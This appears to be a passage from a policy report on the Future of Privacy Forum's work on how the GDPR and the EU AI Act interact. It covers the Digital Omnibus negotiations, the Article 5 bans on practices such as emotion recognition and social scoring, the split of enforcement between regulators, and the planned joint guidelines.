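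The other panellists were wary of reopening the GDPR, for different reasons. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, speaking for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected to omnibus laws in general because they bundle changes to several laws into one deal and leave lawmakers less room to examine each. She argued that the GDPR's real weakness was enforcement, since complainants wait years for decisions and large companies can afford the fines. She wanted to give the DPAs more money instead.

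Gloria González Fuster compared the GDPR to Michelangelo's David and suggested that the EU pretend to change it, as the sculptor reportedly did to satisfy a critic. Stephan Geering of Anthology, an education technology company, also considered the GDPR a success. He criticised the AI Act instead, under which most companies' systems are either high-risk, with very strict duties, or outside that category, with hardly any. This rewards companies for avoiding the label. He wanted all AI developers to have a general duty to take measures in proportion to the risk, and gave companion chatbots as an example of what the Act neglects. He doubted that a looser GDPR would save a company like his much. The UK had relaxed its version after Brexit, but global firms still had to follow the EU's rules and preferred a single standard.

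### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 as two proposals, one amending the AI Act and the other amending the GDPR and other data laws. The table shows the changes that matter most for AI and personal data.

| Subject | The Commission's proposal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI training (Article 88c GDPR) | State that legitimate interests can cover developing and operating AI | Council agreed to a version; Parliament has no position yet |
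| Sensitive data in training (Article 9(2)(k) GDPR) | Tolerate sensitive data left in a dataset or model, with safeguards | Council agreed to a narrower version; Parliament has no position yet |
| Automated decisions (Article 22 GDPR) | Allow them for a contract even if a human could decide instead | Absent from the Council's first draft; Parliament has no position yet |
| Definition of personal data (Article 4(1) GDPR) | Make it depend on whether the particular holder can identify the person | Council rejected it but added a rule on pseudonymised data; Parliament has no position yet |
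| Bias correction (Article 4a AI Act) | Extend the permission to use sensitive data | In force since July 2026 |

The AI part moved quickly because the original August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems was close. The European Parliament approved this part in June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and it took effect in July. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

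The GDPR part has been much harder. Clifford Chance (2026) reported that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion in February 2026 opposing the new definition of personal data, because it would narrow the GDPR's scope and could help companies get around the law. They were milder about the exception for sensitive data in AI development, and wanted its scope and its relationship to the AI Act clarified, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

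The national governments then changed their minds about AI training. The presidency of the Council of the EU suggested in a negotiating paper that the exception for sensitive data be kept but limited to "incidental and residual" processing. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a compromise text of 15 April rejected Article 88c outright. The law firm Noerr regretted that only a recital would now mention the subject, since it thought the article would reduce companies' reliance on consent, which barely works for training. But on 21 October 2026 the Council agreed on a position that puts legitimate interests for AI back into the GDPR's articles.

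Cornelißen (2026) explained in *Daten-Omnibus* that, under the Council's text, the company must still weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. People would also have the GDPR's right to object, whichever lawful basis the company used. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. The ordinary right is weaker, since a company can refuse an objection if it shows compelling grounds. If the Council means the ordinary right, its version covers more cases than the Commission's but gives people weaker protection.

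Under this exception, a company could not deliberately collect sensitive data for training. It would have to delete any it found or, if that was technically impossible, keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. This comes close to the output filter that Christakis favoured. It also accepts technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting, which Lázaro Cabrera had warned against, though the company would still have to ensure that the data did not get out.

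The Council's rule on pseudonymised data could matter more for AI than the provision on legitimate interests. Under the rule, such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. So if banks sold coded loan records to a software company that could not trace the borrowers, the company might not need a lawful basis. The records would become personal data again if the company passed them to someone who could identify the borrowers. A processor working on a bank's behalf would remain under the GDPR.

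The proposed change to Article 22 has attracted less attention. At present, a bank that relies on its contract to justify automatic loan refusals has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if a loan officer could do the job. The Commission's wording would remove that difficulty, although applicants could still demand human intervention and contest the result. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the absence of this change from the Council's first draft in March. But an early draft is weak evidence of the position the governments eventually took, as the reversal on AI training shows.

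Campaigners reacted angrily to the Council's October text. The Austrian privacy group noyb called it "digital expropriation" in the title of its response, *AI* (2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) noted that other groups had described the planned rule as a blanket permission. The rule keeps the balancing test, so "blanket" is too strong. Companies already rely on legitimate interests, and the EDPB accepts that they can, but a DPA that now takes a strict view would find it harder to defend once the GDPR named AI training as a suitable case. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported Article 88c but criticised the governments for leaving the EDPB in charge of interpreting what counts as personal data.

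None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but Germany's reported complaints mostly concerned trade secrets and cookies. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. Members of Parliament have tabled 1,840 amendments, some to strengthen people's rights and some to weaken them further, according to *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler* (Alexandersson, 2026). A draft report in Parliament would strengthen privacy protections and drop some of the relief for companies, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. In the meantime, a company that trains a model has to rely on the current GDPR and Opinion 28/2024.

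### FPF's position on the Omnibus

FPF does not appear to have publicly backed or opposed the Digital Omnibus, though its public comments describe the changes and their importance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026* (2026), a blog post on the year ahead, listed the "surprise reopening" of the GDPR as one of three forces creating a "perfect storm" for data protection. Calling the reopening a surprise is fair after what Gallego had said at FPF's own event, and does not amount to opposing it.

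Corrado (2025) wrote in FPF's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2025 Report* that speakers had emphasised a shift from rewriting the GDPR to refining how it is applied. This describes the panels accurately, and FPF chose the panellists, but it did not adopt their conclusion as its own position. FPF has advised lawmakers before, as it did on the draft AI Act in 2022. It may have given its members a firmer view of the Omnibus in private.

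FPF scheduled its next symposium, "The Next Decade of Data Protection: Retreat or Reinvention?", for 13 October 2026, eight days before the Council reached its position. FPF's invitation, *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2026* (2026), promised a look at "opportunities, conflicts, and paths forward" and mentioned the Omnibus as one of the decade's developments, but did not say whether FPF considered it a retreat or a reinvention.

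## 2026: prohibited AI practices, divided enforcement and the call for joint guidelines

While lawmakers negotiated over the GDPR, FPF turned to the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, which already applied. Between February and April 2026, it published *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of eight blog posts about them. The series is FPF's most detailed public work on how the Act and the GDPR fit together. In it, FPF compares the bans with earlier GDPR decisions and asks what happens if the AI Act bans something that the GDPR would allow.

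### The bans

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 covers:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that a particular person will commit a crime
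- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by their biometric data to deduce certain sensitive characteristics
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with three exceptions

Each ban has several conditions and applies only to uses that meet all of them. The European Commission explained the conditions in guidelines of 4 February 2025, which do not bind the courts. FPF pointed out that the bans target uses of AI rather than the technology, so the same software can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. The Commission also applies the bans to general-purpose AI systems, which Article 5 does not mention. Providers must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to behave in a banned way.

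### Crime prediction

The ban on crime prediction covers AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their behaviour. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police software that predicts riots or terrorism from people's facial features. The Act's preamble lists nationality, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics (European Commission, *Recital 42*).

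As with Article 22 of the GDPR, the scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". Police may use AI to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. According to FPF, the Commission expects any additional factor to be substantial, so adding a token one does not make a banned system lawful. The ban also does not cover predictions about places, most predictions about companies, or predictions of administrative offences.

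FPF cited two Dutch cases. In one, the justice ministry told the probation service to fix or stop using OxRec, an algorithm that estimated the risk of reoffending. The service had used it about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The other case involved Clearview AI, an American company that sells access to a huge database of faces. Clearview argued that its database served the interests of police forces, but the Dutch DPA held that the company could not rely on fighting crime as a legitimate interest. A private company's crime-related AI may therefore lack a lawful basis under the GDPR even if the AI Act does not prohibit it.

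FPF concluded that the ban is narrow and that a system outside it will count as high-risk instead. The second conclusion is too broad, because the Act's high-risk list includes police tools that assess individuals but not software that only predicts where burglaries will happen.

### Scraped faces

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI tools that create or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV footage. This includes databases that could be used for facial recognition, even if that is not their only purpose. The ban does not cover collecting pictures of specific people, scraping voices, or scraping without AI.

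DPAs had punished this kind of scraping well before the AI Act. FPF listed fines against Clearview of €20 million in Italy and €20 million in France, both in 2022, and about €30 million in the Netherlands in 2024. The authorities found that the company had no lawful basis, broke the rules on sensitive data and violated people's rights to see and erase their data. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the GDPR offers no legal basis for such scraping, so the ban forbids little that was previously lawful. However, it also covers companies that sell scraping tools without collecting any faces themselves, which the GDPR might not cover.

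FPF noticed that the Act bans creating and expanding these databases, but apparently not searching one that already exists. FPF thought the Law Enforcement Directive, the GDPR's counterpart for the police, would have much the same effect as a ban, because it allows the processing of biometric data for identification only where strictly necessary. FPF was less sure whether European police could use a database built outside the EU.

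The ban also doesn't cover scraping faces to train AI that generates pictures of fictitious people, but FPF warned that data protection and copyright law still apply. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July draft, supports the warning about data protection. It applies the GDPR's usual test for legitimate interests to such scraping and suggests filters that keep out certain categories of data. FPF was also concerned about deepfakes. In March it reported that Parliament wanted the AI omnibus to ban non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and noted that other deepfakes would remain outside Article 5.

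### Emotion recognition

Employers, schools and universities may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets workplaces and education broadly, to include job applications and university admissions. It interprets the exceptions narrowly, so monitoring staff for stress or burnout does not count as medical. The ban does not cover detecting fatigue in pilots, because fatigue is a physical state rather than an emotion, or inferring emotions from written text, which involves no biometric data.

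FPF found several cases where it is unclear whether the ban applies. A company might use software mainly to transcribe meetings, though it can also detect emotions. A shop may lawfully analyse its customers' emotions, but the same cameras could record its staff. The ban also mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, so it is unclear whether the ban covers software that predicts from an employee's face that they plan to resign. The Dutch DPA thinks the ban covers intentions too.

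In an earlier GDPR case, the Hungarian DPA ordered Budapest Bank in 2022 to stop analysing emotions in the voices of its customers and employees. It emphasised that employees are in a weak position relative to their employer, and the AI Act's ban is based on the same reasoning.

FPF's most important point about this ban concerns the meaning of "biometric data". Under the GDPR, the term covers only data that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The AI Act's definition omits that condition. The Commission's guidelines apply the Act's broader definition to the ban, but FPF objected that the Act's Recital 14 requires the term to be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR. Under the GDPR's definition, the ban would not cover many emotion recognition systems, because they can analyse a face or voice without identifying anyone. It might not even have covered Budapest Bank's software,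 since the Hungarian DPA did not classify the voice data as biometric.

FPF was right to ask for clarification, but the Commission's reading is better. Lawmakers left the identification requirement out of the Act's definition, and putting it back would defeat much of the ban's purpose.

### Social scoring and credit scoring

The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score leads to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. Companies as well as governments are subject to the ban. Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, traced the ban to China's Social Credit System and wrote that the Act was not meant to prohibit the scoring already common in Europe.

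A bank can therefore score loan applicants on their income and repayments, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. It would risk breaking the ban if it added unrelated information, such as how applicants behave on social media. For consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive already forbids taking data from social networks. As in SCHUFA, having a loan officer make the final decision would not necessarily help, because the ban still applies if the score plays a significant enough part in that decision.

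The Commission's guidelines cite SCHUFA to show that a credit score can be an "evaluation" of a person. FPF added the Dutch tax authority's register of suspected fraud, which combined data from the authority's own systems, other public bodies and third parties. The Dutch DPA found that the register had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. FPF connected the ban to the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, which restricts the reuse of data for incompatible purposes. FPF concluded that scoring outside the ban must still comply with the GDPR.

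### Which law prevails?

The first post in the series raised the opposite problem, a practice that complies with the GDPR but breaks the AI Act. FPF reasoned as follows:

1. Under Article 2(7), the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR.
2. FPF takes this to mean that the GDPR has priority. The Act is not a *lex specialis*, a specific law that overrides a more general one.
3. Article 22 of the GDPR permits some automated decisions, for instance with the person's explicit consent.
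4. A practice banned by the AI Act could involve such a decision and meet one of those exceptions. It is then unclear which law prevails.

FPF thought the Commission's guidelines had weakened the first step. Under the guidelines, data protection laws "remain unaffected and continue to apply alongside the AI Act". The difference is slight, but "alongside" suggests two laws of equal standing, whereas FPF reads the Act as putting the GDPR first.

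Suppose a lender persuaded applicants to consent explicitly to a credit score based on their social media activity. If the lender also met every other GDPR requirement, which would be difficult, Article 22 would allow the automated decision, but the AI Act would probably ban the score.

The lender can obey both laws by not using the score, so they do not really conflict here. Consent lifts the GDPR's own restriction on automated decisions, but it does not give the lender a right to make them. The ban also does not "affect" the GDPR, since every duty and right in it stays the same. Article 5(8) of the AI Act supports this reading because it preserves prohibitions in other EU laws and does not mention permissions.

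The EDPB has taken this approach to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and is also without prejudice to the GDPR. The DSA bans advertisements that platforms target by profiling people with sensitive data. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), that ban applies even if the platform has a lawful basis and a valid exception for sensitive data under the GDPR. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) noted that respondents welcomed its confirmation that the two laws have equal rank and need to be interpreted compatibly. There seems to be little reason for the AI Act's bans to work differently.

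A conflict would be more serious if another law required the banned practice. National law could not, because an EU regulation takes precedence over it, but another EU law could in theory. The nearest example in the series is EU anti-money-laundering law, which obliges banks to screen their customers. FPF noted that the ban on crime prediction may apply to this screening. But a bank can satisfy both laws by having staff assess suspicious transactions instead of relying solely on profiles.

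FPF's evidence for a conflict was that DPAs had allowed some facial recognition systems and had found fixable problems with emotion recognition. In the Budapest Bank case, however, the bank had to stop analysing emotions. The Hungarian DPA left open whether an employer could justify such analysis by weighing its interests separately against those of its staff. Even if an employer could justify it today, the AI Act would forbid it unless it served a medical or safety purpose. The AI Act is therefore stricter than the GDPR on this point, but an employer can comply with both.

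Looking beyond the bans, Arnal (2025) argued in *Unfit for purpose* that the two laws impose overlapping and "at times conflicting" requirements on credit scoring. Lenders do have to reconcile two sets of duties, but this is a different problem from deciding which law prevails where a ban applies.

### Who enforces the bans

Two regulators can disagree about the same system even if the two laws are compatible. A panel at FPF's 2024 symposium discussed this as "double jeopardy", the risk of punishment under both laws for the same conduct. In 2025, a panel of DPAs again discussed how to divide the work between regulators.

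EU law limits double punishment but does not rule it out. In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the Court of Justice accepted that two authorities could penalise the same conduct under different laws if the rules were clear, the authorities coordinated and the total penalty was proportionate. Under Article 99(7) of the AI Act, authorities should also consider fines already imposed under other laws for the same activity. A company that scrapes facial images could therefore face two fines, but the second authority should take the first fine into account.

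By February 2026, the division of work had become more complicated. FPF found that most countries that had appointed their market surveillance authorities had split enforcement of the bans among several bodies. EU product safety law usually divides enforcement this way, with each regulator covering the sector it knows. The table shows the arrangements FPF described in two countries at that time.

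| | France | Ireland (draft law of 4 February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and real-time identification | "Certain parts" of the bans, not yet specified |
| Other authorities | The media regulator and the consumer protection directorate: manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities | The Central Bank: financial services it regulates; the Workplace Relations Commission: employment; the media regulator: certain bans on online platforms |
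| Coordination | Not described | A new AI Office of Ireland, planned by 2 August 2026 |

If a bank analysed the emotions of its call centre staff, France's DPA would handle the case under both laws. Under the Irish draft, the Workplace Relations Commission would apply the AI Act's ban, the DPA would apply the GDPR, and the Central Bank might also be involved. The French arrangement looks better for this ban, since the DPA already has experience of the issue. It would work less well for manipulation, which consumer and media regulators know better.

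FPF expected this fragmentation to produce different interpretations of the bans. It added that EU treaties guarantee the independence of DPAs, which further complicates coordination. The ban on police use of real-time facial recognition has some coordination built in, because police who use it under an exception must notify both the market surveillance authority and the DPA each time, as FPF explained in the last post. But each country must first pass a law choosing which exceptions to allow and for which crimes, so practice may still vary.

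FPF also reported in February 2026 that no authority had announced any enforcement of the bans. Authorities had been able to enforce them for only six months, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence about whether companies were complying. The GDPR cases were still the best guide to how regulators might treat these practices.

### The guidance FPF asked for

One of the two requests in FPF's first post was for the Commission to clarify whether the bans cover AI that an organisation develops for itself. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but the Commission's guidelines define "putting into service" to include "in-house development or deployment". It is therefore unclear whether a bank that builds a social scoring tool for its own use breaks the law while developing the tool or only when it starts using it. The Act's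 text favours the second answer, since it defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use.

FPF also suggested that the EDPB issue "dedicated guidelines" to make interpretation of the bans and the GDPR more consistent. The EDPB and the Commission were already working on joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR. In 2025, after some tension, they had agreed to "closely cooperate" on these, according to MLex's *EU Commission, data regulators face uneasy collaboration on AI Act, GDPR interplay*. *French privacy regulator takes lead role in AI Act-GDPR interplay guidelines* (Newman, 2025) reported that the French DPA led the drafting for the data protection side.

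Officials gave different dates for publication. In October 2025 the Commission expected to issue guidance on the Act's relationship to other EU laws around the third quarter of 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay*). A month later the European Data Protection Supervisor hoped to have the joint guidelines ready by early 2026 (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In March 2026 an official said the guidelines would not be held until the Omnibus negotiations finished (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). By June a draft was expected "soon" and a final version possibly by the end of 2026 (Roccia, *A view from Brussels*).

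The EDPB's plans address some of the problems FPF had raised elsewhere. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, told a conference in Dublin that the guidelines would include concrete examples and cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. Roccia reported that they might let an organisation complete its DPIA and FRIA in one document, which would save a bank, for example, some repetition. The session's slides, *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, also list responsibility along the supply chain and AI decision-making. Guidance on AI decision-making could settle how Article 22 of the GDPR relates to the AI Act. The slides do not list the AI Act's Article 5 bans, on which FPF had specifically asked for guidance.
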